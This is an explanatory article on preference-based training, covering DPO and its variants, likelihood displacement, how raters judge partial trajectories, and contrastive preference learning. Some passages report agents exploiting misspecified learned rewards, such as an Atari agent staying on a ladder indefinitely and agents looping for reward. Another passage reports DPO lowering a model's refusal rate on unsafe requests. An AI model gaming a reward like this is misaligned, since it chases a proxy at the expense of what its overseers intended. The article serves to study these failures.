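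The missing α log Z(x) adds the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two of those answers are compared. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference policy gives every answer some probability, exactly one of the rewards that differ only by such a prompt-dependent amount has the form of an implicit reward. Two segments that start in different states would leave two different constants, which sequential versions of DPO have to handle.

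### What training does, and what it still needs

Each training step raises the log probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by α times the probability that the implicit rewards currently give to the wrong choice. This probability is 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference and all implicit rewards are zero. It shrinks as the preferred answer's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected answer's and grows if it falls, so pairs ranked in the wrong order have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they tried a simpler loss without this weighting.

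DPO removes the separately trained reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. It needs only the probabilities that the model being trained and a reference model give to answers already in the dataset. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did about as well as PPO or better.

DPO keeps the rest of the RLHF pipeline in another form. A reward can still be calculated from a DPO-trained model by comparing its probabilities with the reference model's. The loss includes both the Bradley–Terry assumption and the reference policy, and the result can depend on which pairs the raters saw.

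The reference policy can differ from the behaviour policy, which wrote the answers and does not appear in the loss. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the two are the same because the reference model generates the pairs. But developers usually want to reuse public datasets. For one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 dialogues whose final answers came from an unidentified language model, so they trained another model to imitate the preferred answers and used it as the reference policy.

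### When DPO and the two-stage method agree

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum. The Bradley–Terry loss of any reward equals the DPO loss of the policy that is best for that reward, because the two losses contain the same differences. Every policy is also the best one for some reward, provided policies can give each answer any probability. So a reward has the lowest possible Bradley–Terry loss exactly when its best policy has the lowest possible DPO loss.

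This proof assumes that the policy is flexible enough and that a lowest loss exists, but not that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If people choose in some other way, DPO and the two-stage method still produce the same policy, but it may be a bad one. A correct preference model and enough data make the shared policy a good one.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give an exact test of whether the Bradley–Terry model can represent a set of preferences. The test converts each choice probability p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and adds these up around a triangle of answers: first against second, second against third, third against first. The model can represent the preferences only if every triangle adds up to zero. Circular preferences fail this test, but preferences with a consistent order can fail too. Suppose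 raters prefer C to B, B to A and C to A, each 73% of the time. The log-odds around the triangle are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores predict about 66% for C over B and for B over A, and 80% for C over A, instead of 73% for all three. A larger network cannot fix this, because the error comes from giving each answer a single score.

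Even unlimited preference data can be insufficient if some answers never appear in it. In the three-answer example, suppose raters only ever compare A with B. The loss is then lowest when B is 1.63 times as likely as A, whatever the probability of C. A policy that answers C 99% of the time can therefore have the same loss as one that almost never does. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar example with infinitely many solutions. In the two-stage method, the comparisons also contain no information about C, but the reward model still gives C a score, and the KL penalty then determines its probability. If that score is between 0 and 2, C has a probability between 0.13 and 0.53.

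Reaching the optimum also doesn't guarantee that the trained model ranks answers the way people do. DPO changes how likely two answers are relative to the reference policy, so a strong preference in the reference policy can survive training. With α at 2 in the example, the best policy still gives A slightly more probability than B. Wills and colleagues therefore treat DPO's accuracy on pairs as a measure of whether probabilities moved in the right direction, not of how good the model's answers are.

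### Near-certain preferences

The loss may have no minimum when raters always agree. If everyone prefers y⁺ to y⁻, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when the reward gap is infinite, and the best policy never produces y⁻. The KL term doesn't change the policy that training approaches, however large α is, because any finite penalty is negligible next to an infinite gap.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that small datasets make this common. If people prefer one answer 80% of the time, three raters will all choose it about half the time. With a single label per pair, the recorded preference is always unanimous. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even though the true preference justifies only a modest gap.

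The two-stage method has the same problem in theory, but in practice developers regularise the reward model and stop training it early, so its scores stay finite. The KL penalty can then limit how far the policy moves. If the reward gap and α are both 5, for example, the second stage changes the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of only 2.7. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also describes the learned reward as a source of regularisation that DPO gives up. DPO users can stop training early too, but then how far the policy moves depends on the stopping time as well as α.

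The proposed alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the reward with the probability that an answer beats one drawn from the behaviour policy. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always counts. The resulting loss for a recorded pair is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\right)^2.$$

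DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a gap of 1/(2α). Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and raters always prefer the first. DPO moves the first answer's probability towards 1 for every α. IPO moves it to 0.99 if α is 0.1, to 0.62 if α is 1, and to 0.51 if α is 10.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also simulated raters who were indifferent between 1,000 answers, so the best policy was to choose uniformly. They trained DPO and IPO on 1,000 random comparisons. By luck, some answers won every comparison they appeared in and others lost every one. DPO gave some of the losers a probability of effectively zero, even with strong regularisation, while IPO stayed close to uniform. These experiments used small tables of probabilities, not language models. The evidence from language models is less favourable to new losses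 in general. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants did significantly better than the original.

Under IPO, the optimal policy also depends on how the behaviour policy sampled the compared answers, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives an explicit formula for this dependence. In the three-answer example, C's win rate exceeds B's by 15 percentage points if the answer each is compared with is nearly always A, but by 23 points if it is nearly always C. The log-ratio gap between C and B changes in proportion, although the raters' preferences are the same. With a flexible policy and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO would reach the same optimum in both cases.

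IPO also does not keep every answer near its reference probability. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities, so both probabilities can move far from the reference together.

### Policies that cannot express the reward

The remaining premise is that the policy can give each answer any probability. No language model can do this, because it has far more possible answers than parameters, so changing the probability of one answer changes many others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can then fail even with unlimited comparisons, raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and exact optimisation.

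They rewrite DPO's task as finding the policy that minimises

$$\sum_{y,y'} n(y,y')\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{true}}(y\succ y')\,\|\,P_\pi(y\succ y')\big),$$

where n(y, y′) is the number of times the dataset compares the two answers. P_true is the raters' choice probability, and P_π is the one that the implicit rewards predict. If some policy in the class predicts every choice correctly, all the terms are zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise DPO has to compromise, and it fits the most frequent pairs best. Statisticians call such a model *misspecified*.

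In their example, adapted here to the answers A, B and C with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the reference policy is uniform and the trained policy has a single parameter θ. The three probabilities are proportional to 1, e^θ and e^(−θ). Raising θ makes B more likely and C less likely, and no setting can make both more likely than A. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, DPO raises θ until B is the right distance ahead of A. This also lowers the probability of C, the best answer. With α at 1, the results are:

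| | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A–B | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs B–C | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| Two-stage method, exact rewards | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1.42 |

DPO makes the policy worse than the reference in the second row and better in the third. These rows differ only in which pairs the raters saw. The two-stage method cannot do worse than the reference if its rewards are exact, because it can always keep the reference policy, which has no KL penalty. It also fits the policy to the rewards of all three answers, even those that were rare in the comparisons.

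The assumption of exact rewards favours the two-stage method, since a reward model is also a network of limited size. The example still shows that covering every answer is not enough, because DPO fails even though the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third.

The remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of every answer in the dataset. With enough unrestricted offsets, the model could fit any set of preferences without changing the policy. Gopalan and colleagues therefore allow only offsets that would not change the policy the two-stage method finds, at least when α is large and the policy stays near the reference. In the example, B and C must have the same offset. An offset of 1.5 for both accounts for most of their lead over A, but it leaves B half a point too high and C half a point too low, and only lowering θ can correct this. The policy moves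 towards C whichever pair is most common, as long as the comparisons cover all three answers. Enforcing the restriction on offsets exactly takes too much computation for large models, so the algorithm uses a penalty within each batch of data.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and then tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in subjects from law to chemistry. Its accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO, 32% after IPO and 39% after AuxDPO. When they trained it on preference pairs made from the exam questions, accuracy reached 47% with DPO and 52% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's advantage was clearest when they trained only a small part of the network, as the theory predicts, because a policy with fewer adjustable parameters can express fewer rewards.

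### Why a preferred answer can become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answers as well as the rejected ones, and this can be correct. In the original three-answer example, B beats A in most comparisons, but B's optimal probability is 0.29, slightly below its reference value of 0.30, because C is better than both.

The average log ratio also gives a reason to expect some decline. Weighted by the reference probabilities, the three log ratios in that example average −0.33. This average is always minus the KL divergence of the reference policy from the trained one, so it can never be positive. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument from this fact that DPO inevitably makes preferred answers less likely. The argument holds if the preferred answers are distributed like samples from the reference policy,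 as they roughly are when developers have trained the reference to imitate them. It does not cover preferred answers that are much better than the reference policy's usual ones.

Neither point explains the large declines that researchers have seen. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the phenomenon *likelihood displacement*, and start from the fact that DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two log ratios. Suppose a dataset prefers B to A and contains no other pairs. With the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, these two policies have exactly the same loss:

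| | A (rejected) | B (preferred) | C (not compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Policy 1 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Policy 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Policy 2 has made the preferred answer less likely and moved most of the probability to C. This is harmless if C is a good answer and may be dangerous if it isn't.

Which policy training reaches depends on how the network represents the answers. A language model stores a vector for each token, and a token becomes more likely when the model's internal state points in the direction of its vector. A DPO step moves the internal state towards the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected one's. If the two vectors are similar, most of this movement cancels, and what is left may point towards a third token. Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers, and found that teaching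 a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. The same happened with IPO, whose loss, like DPO's, depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities.

They then trained Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented this drop. It worked better than the common remedy of adding a supervised loss term that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer. Such a term does limit how much probability the preferred answers lose. The training runs in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* included one, and their preferred answers lost little probability.

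Similar answers to different prompts can also interfere with one another. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and of other answers with a similar meaning. These side effects accumulated over steps on many pairs, which the paper suggests as a cause of displacement.

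Lowering the probability of rejected answers has another side effect, known as the squeezing effect. When a training step lowers the probability of one token, it raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this in a 410-million-parameter model, where the preferred and rejected answers both lost probability to outputs in which the model was already confident.

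*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the derivation of DPO, showing that the same loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If t is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its reference probability, its contribution to the KL penalty is proportional to t log t. This is zero at t = 1 and lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, so cutting an answer's probability to 37% of its reference value reduces the penalty. In the full KL divergence, the answers that gain probability offset this reduction, but nothing offsets it when the penalty covers only two answers. The best policy for this objective cuts both answers' probabilities to at most 37% of their reference values if some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, which is usually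 the case because there are so many possible answers.

This result shows that DPO's loss allows a severe decline, but it doesn't show that training must produce one. The proposed remedy, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. The new loss has the same form as DPO's, except that α is divided by t for each answer, so an answer that has lost half its probability is regularised twice as strongly. When Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to summarise Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

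## What people judge when they compare unfinished behaviour

A language model's answer is complete when a rater sees it. A segment of robot behaviour often stops in the middle of the task, so a rater who prefers one segment may be judging what happened in it, how good the decisions were, or how promising the situation is at the end. The label records only which segment the rater preferred, so the designers of an algorithm that learns a reward from it have to assume what the rater was judging. If they assume wrongly, the algorithm can reward the wrong behaviour.

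### Three ways to score a segment

Most RLHF methods for sequential tasks assume that raters compare partial returns. Knox and colleagues thought it implausible that people ignore where a segment starts and ends, and proposed the optimal advantage instead. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed the *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus the rater's own estimate of what will follow. For a segment that runs from state s₀ to state s_T, without discounting, the scores are:

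| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$ |
| Optimal advantage | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)\big]$ |
| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + \hat V(s_T)$ |

In each case, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a choice probability. The starred values assume optimal behaviour in the world as it really is, whereas V̂ is whatever the rater expects, right or wrong. (Cho and colleagues use a further variant, in which the behaviour policy continues after the action.)

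When actions have certain results, Q*(s_t, a_t) equals the reward plus the value of the next state. The values in the middle of the segment then cancel, leaving

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0).$$

If the rater has correct beliefs and expects optimal behaviour, optimal advantage and bootstrapped return differ only by the value of the starting state, so they predict the same choices between segments that start in the same state. If both segments also run to the end of the task, partial return predicts those choices too.

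Partial return and optimal advantage can rank unfinished segments differently. In a grid task where every step has a reward of −1, Knox and colleagues compare a two-step segment that goes towards the goal with one that goes away from it. The partial returns are equal, but each step away loses 2 compared with the best action, because the robot also has to come back. The segments' optimal advantages are therefore 0 and −4, and a Bradley–Terry rater who uses them prefers the first segment 98% of the time.

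Another of their examples shows a fast car near a brick wall. In one segment, the car heads for the wall, but the recording stops before it crashes. In the other, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Partial return favours the first segment because nothing bad has happened in it yet.

In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a robot searches a grid for treasure. In one segment it moves one step left, to the edge of the grid, and in the other it moves two steps right, towards the treasure. A rater who wrongly believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer the step left.

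The table gives numerical values for these cases. Both grid segments start five steps from the goal. A scrape subtracts 1 from the total reward and a crash subtracts 100. The treasure is in the last of eight cells in a row, the robot starts in the second, and every step subtracts 1. For the mistaken rater, the table uses the values that would be correct if the row of cells did wrap around.

| Segment | Partial return | Optimal advantage | Bootstrapped return |
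|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: towards the goal | −2 | 0 | −5 |
| Grid: away from the goal | −2 | −4 | −9 |
| Car: heads for the wall | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Car: escapes with a scrape | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Treasure: one step left | −1 | −2 | −8 |
| Treasure: two steps right | −2 | 0 | −6 |
| Mistaken rater: one step left | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Mistaken rater: two steps right | −2 | −4 | −6 |

Optimal advantage does not penalise the scrape, since the scrape was the best outcome still available, but bootstrapped return does, because it does not adjust for a bad start.

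The cases above don't involve chance, but the block task does. A toss that lands in the bin has a partial return and a bootstrapped return of 1, but an optimal advantage of −0.4. A carry that drops the block scores 0 on all three. So a rater who judges by either kind of return prefers the lucky toss, while one who judges by optimal advantage prefers the unlucky carry.

### How people judged a delivery game

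Knox and colleagues tested partial return and optimal advantage on raters recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The raters saw a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, and either one ended the trip. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Roadblocks cost another $1, and coins gave $1 back. The raters learned these rules from instructions and practice drives, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. The researchers designed the game so that bad moves are easy to spot but the best route usually isn't. This makes it a demanding test for optimal advantage, which assumes that raters can recognise the best actions.

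Of the 143 raters, 58 scored too low on a test of the rules, and another 35 preferred hitting a sheep at least once. The researchers dropped both groups, which left 50 raters and 1,812 preferences. They measured how well each score predicted held-out preferences, using the usual loss for training reward models. They also fitted a more flexible model with free weights on the partial return and on the values of the first and last states. The table's last column converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave to the rater's choice.

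| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Optimal advantage | 0.573 | 56% |
| Free weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Optimal advantage predicts the choices better than partial return, but no model predicts them well. One reason is that raters could answer "same", which counts as half a preference for each segment, and no model's loss on such an answer can fall below 0.693. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two scores disagree, so the difference in how well they predict choices may be smaller on ordinary data.

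The free weights also allow a comparison with bootstrapped return. Relative to a weight of 1 on partial return, the fitted weights are 0.94 on the final state's value and −0.53 on the starting state's value. These two weights would be 1 and −1 if raters judged by optimal advantage, 1 and 0 if they judged by bootstrapped return with correct beliefs, and 0 and 0 if they judged by partial return. The raters therefore gave almost full weight to where a segment ended and about half weight to where it began, which puts them midway between optimal advantage and bootstrapped return. Because the game involves no chance, these results can't show whether raters forgive bad luck.

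The researchers also learned rewards from the preferences, computed the best policy for each reward, and scored that policy on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is optimal. With about 180 or more preferences, both methods always scored above 0.9. With 18 to 91 preferences, the method based on optimal advantage reached that level more often. A version of bootstrapped return that used the optimal values never did better than optimal advantage.

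Partial return did this well only with data from a second round of collection, which the researchers ran solely to help it. That round included segments that end early. These fix the constant added to each step's reward, which comparisons between equal-length segments leave undetermined. Without these segments, the policy learned from partial returns scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the one learned from optimal advantages scored 0.999.

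In simulations on 100 random versions of the game, each method worked best on preferences that matched its assumption. Assuming partial return when the simulated raters used optimal advantage did less damage than the reverse.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why it is often harmless to assume that raters judge segments by partial return when they actually judge by optimal advantage. A learner that makes this assumption looks for a number for each action, such that the sums over segments predict the raters' choices. If raters judge by optimal advantage, the optimal advantages are such numbers, so with enough data the learner finds them and treats them as rewards.

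A best action has an advantage of 0, and any other action has a negative advantage. So no policy's total advantage can exceed 0, and a policy reaches 0 only by always taking a best action. The best policies for the mistaken reward are therefore also the best policies for the true one.

Optimal advantage is in fact the true reward with a shaping term b(s) = V*(s):

$$A^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big] - V^*(s).$$

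This shaping is especially helpful because each action's immediate reward already includes its later consequences, so the agent doesn't have to plan ahead. The discount factor used in training also no longer affects which policy is best. In simulations, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward.

Comparisons of equal-length segments cannot reveal whether the estimated scores are all wrong by the same constant, and this error can mislead an agent that treats the scores as rewards. If the scores in the grid task are all too high by 1.5, a step away from the goal scores −0.5 and the step back scores 1.5, for a total of 1, so the agent can collect more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the scores are too low, the agent may end a task that it should continue. An agent that takes the highest-scoring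 action in each state avoids both errors, because the constant changes every action's score equally.

Knox and colleagues compared these two kinds of agent in 1,080 simulated runs on small grids, and the agents performed differently in only 75. To predict which agent would do better, the researchers checked whether any loop had a positive total and whether the truly best policy ends the task. This prediction was right in 73 of the 75 runs, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal. Adding segments that continue past the end of a task with zero reward brought the best action's score closer to 0 but did not remove the problem.

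The same reasoning offers another way to understand chatbot training. Developers often train a model to maximise the score of its next reply, as if the conversation ended there. This is short-sighted if the score is a reward, but correct if raters already consider how the reply will affect the rest of the conversation, because the score is then an optimal advantage. The 2023 simulations used only grids, so they don't show whether people judge conversations this way.

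### Raters with false beliefs

Optimal advantage measures the rater's goals only if the rater knows how the world works. Marklund and Van Roy object that people often don't, and that one reason to build AI systems is to make good decisions where people can't.

In the treasure example, the mistaken rater prefers the step left. Suppose the learning algorithm assumes that the rater knows the grid has solid edges. It will then attribute the choice to a large reward on the left, so the learned reward will reflect the rater's mistake as well as the rater's goal. A robot trained on that reward will go left, although the rater wanted it to reach the treasure.

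Bootstrapped return fits two functions, a reward r for each step and a value V for the state where the segment ends. The data can distinguish them because V counts only once, at the end. If two segments end in the same state, V cancels, and only the rewards along the way affect the choice. After fitting both, the learner keeps r, discards V and plans with its own knowledge of the world. For example, a chess rater who cares only about winning may still prefer segments that capture the opponent's queen. The learner should attribute that preference to V, so that r rewards only winning.

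Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works for raters who satisfy two axioms. Both concern the rater's preferences over complete futures, which go on forever and may involve chance:

1. Some reward function expresses these preferences. Roughly, the rater prefers the future with the higher expected total reward.
2. The rater imagines some continuation of each segment, and prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the complete future that begins with it. The imagined continuation follows a fixed policy and fixed transition probabilities, and its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it starts.

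Under these axioms, some pair (r, V) reproduces all the rater's choices between segments. In every such pair, r also represents the rater's preferences over complete futures. The continuation the rater imagines doesn't have to be realistic.

The proof subtracts the imagined continuation's average reward per step from the rater's true reward. This long-run average is the same from every state, so every reward falls by the same constant, which is harmless because the theorem treats all futures as equally long. The adjusted rewards after the segment then have a finite expected total, V, even though the future is endless.

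Learning r without any assumption about rater noise takes a lot of data, because raters have to compare segments of every length. Long segments can then replace lotteries. If the gamble between r_win and −10 could be repeated, a rater could compare a long run of gambles, half of them won, with an equally long run of safe choices. The rater's preference would show whether r_win is above 10.

Marklund and Van Roy also tested the method on two simulated raters who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One had correct beliefs about the walls, and the other thought the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. They made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of short segments to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid with 25 cells.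 Larger values of V slowed learning, and comparing only segments that stopped in the same state sped it up. The simulated raters followed the bootstrapped return exactly, so this experiment shows that the method can work but not that people judge this way.

If the learner assumes the wrong score, the outcome depends on which score it assumes and which one the rater uses. The table shows whether unlimited data guarantee a reward that matches the rater's goals, when the learner itself knows how the world works.

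| What the rater uses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes optimal advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Optimal advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in this table, partly because it includes partial return as the special case where V is always zero. But it protects against false beliefs only if raters actually judge by it. If a mistaken rater judges by optimal advantage instead, the mistake affects the score of every step, and the learner cannot distinguish it from a reward. The raters in the delivery game judged only partly by bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting state, which would let the model fit such raters.

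### Treating means as ends

If Marklund and Van Roy are right about how people judge, raters often use bootstrapped return while the learner assumes they use partial return, as in the bottom left cell of the table. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this mismatch can cause severe misalignment.

When raters compare single moves from the same state, they prefer the move that leads to a more promising state. A learner that gives each state a reward and assumes partial return will therefore assign high reward to the promising states themselves. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the raters' value function plus a constant.

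A task with three states illustrates the consequences. The agent starts in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and arrives at a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M and sends it back to the ordinary state. If M is 20 and ε is 1/15, an agent that always moves on averages about 1.12 per step. One that stays on the stepping stone averages −1, the worst possible result.

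The stepping stone has a high value because the goal comes next. Suppose the learned reward mixes some of this value into the true reward:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V^*.$$

The agent can then collect a positive reward at every step by staying on the stepping stone, but can visit the goal only about once in 17 steps. With these numbers, staying on the stepping stone becomes the best policy once β exceeds about 13%. If M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, a β of just over 0.2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed amount of mixing, however small, makes staying the best policy if M is large enough and ε small enough.

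Optimal advantage also includes expectations about the future, but it doesn't make the agent linger, because it subtracts the value of the agent's current state. Staying on the stepping stone has an advantage of −2.12, which is the reward of −1 minus the average of 1.12 that the agent gives up by waiting. Whether a learner ends up with the value function or the optimal advantage can depend on the form of its reward function. Both scores predict the same choices if the result of each action is certain and raters with correct beliefs compare single moves from a shared state. A reward function that scores states can then fit these choices only with the value function, whereas one that scores actions can also fit them with the optimal advantage.

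Something similar happened in Atari experiments that Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018, which Marklund and colleagues cite. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game, so the agent could reach the real goal at most once but could collect reward without end by staying on the ladder. The learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V*, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the agent got stuck in the way the theorem describes.

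### Changing what raters score

Developers could also ask raters to use the score that the algorithm assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways to do this in the delivery game. One group saw each segment's score next to it, another learned to calculate the score, and a third only had the question worded differently. The researchers compared each group with a control group to see whether its choices fitted the intended score better and whether the algorithm then learned a better reward.

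| Method | Intended score | Raters (control group) | Choices closer to the score? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 39 (42) | Yes | Yes |
| Display | Optimal advantage | 43 (42) | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 (10) | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Optimal advantage | 10 (10) | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 (10) | Yes | Yes |
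| Training, then a new game | Optimal advantage | 10 (10) | No | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 9 (9) | Yes | Yes |
| Question | Optimal advantage | 9 (9) | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

Displaying the scores changed people's choices even though the researchers never told them to use the numbers. Real developers can't do this, because calculating the scores requires the reward they are trying to learn. Training raters doesn't have this drawback, but those who learned to use partial return produced a worse reward than the control group. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguities of partial return itself, so getting raters to agree more closely with a score does little good if the score omits information needed to learn the reward.

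Raters learned a score in the delivery game and then compared a spaceship's movements in a new game with different rules. The training carried over for partial return but not for optimal advantage. Raters who had learned optimal advantage reported more difficulty concentrating and applying it, and the researchers suspect that the calculation tired them out. The control group's choices were also already fairly close to optimal advantage, which left less room for improvement.

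Changing the question is the easiest method. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved choices towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had little effect, perhaps because people already tend to judge that way.

To introduce luck, the researchers added tunnels that carry the van to a random place, either closer to the destination or further from it. They again asked one group of ten raters about decision-making, which had no significant effect. They asked another group which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping they would judge by the rewards and the change in prospects, including luck. The question didn't significantly move choices towards that score, but it did move them towards optimal advantage, which ignores luck.

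These groups were small, and the statistical tests compared individual choices, not raters, so a few unusual people could have influenced the results. All the raters had also learned the true rewards beforehand, whereas in most applications developers don't know the raters' own goals. The researchers suggest that developers could deliberately use different questions to collect different information. For example, raters who judge outcomes can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while raters who judge decisions can show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

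## Direct preference learning over sequences of decisions

DPO's formula for turning a reward into a policy assumes that the episode ends after one answer. In a longer task, an action's value also depends on what follows it, so the formula gains a term for the value of the next state. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids estimating this term by assuming that raters judge segments by optimal advantage, which already includes the consequences of each action. Its method, CPL, learns a policy from comparisons without a reward model, a value function or trial and error.

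### Advantages as log probabilities

CPL builds on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a bonus of −α log π(a|s) for every action on top of the reward. The bonus is larger for less likely actions, so it favours policies that spread their choices. In each state, the best policy maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\big[Q^*(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],$$

where Q* now includes future bonuses as well as future rewards. This is the objective from the DPO derivation with Q* in place of the reward and no reference policy, so the solution has the same form:

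$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{Z(s)}, \qquad V^*(s) = \alpha\log Z(s).$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a).$$

In the block task, carrying is worth 0.9 and tossing 0.5. With α at 0.5, the best policy carries the block 69% of the time, and the advantages of carrying and tossing are −0.19 and −0.59. With α at 0.1, it carries the block 98% of the time, and the advantages are close to the 0 and −0.4 of ordinary reinforcement learning. The two advantages differ by 0.4 in both cases.

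If raters choose between segments according to the sum of these advantages, α log π can replace the advantage in the Bradley–Terry formula. The CPL loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPL}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\sum_{t}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t^+\mid s_t^+) - \sum_{t}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\right)\right],$$

where plus and minus mark the preferred and rejected segments. DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single action, both start in the same state, and the score is measured relative to a reference policy.

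Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy if it has unlimited comparisons from raters who judge this way. The proof uses the fact that a policy's probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This constraint also removes the unknown constant that is a problem for methods that learn advantages from equal-length segments. Adding 1.5 to every advantage would multiply every probability by the same factor, so the probabilities would no longer add up to 1.

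As with DPO, every policy is optimal for some reward, in this case α log π. With too few comparisons, the learned policy's reward may not match what the raters wanted.

### Tests on simulated robot arms

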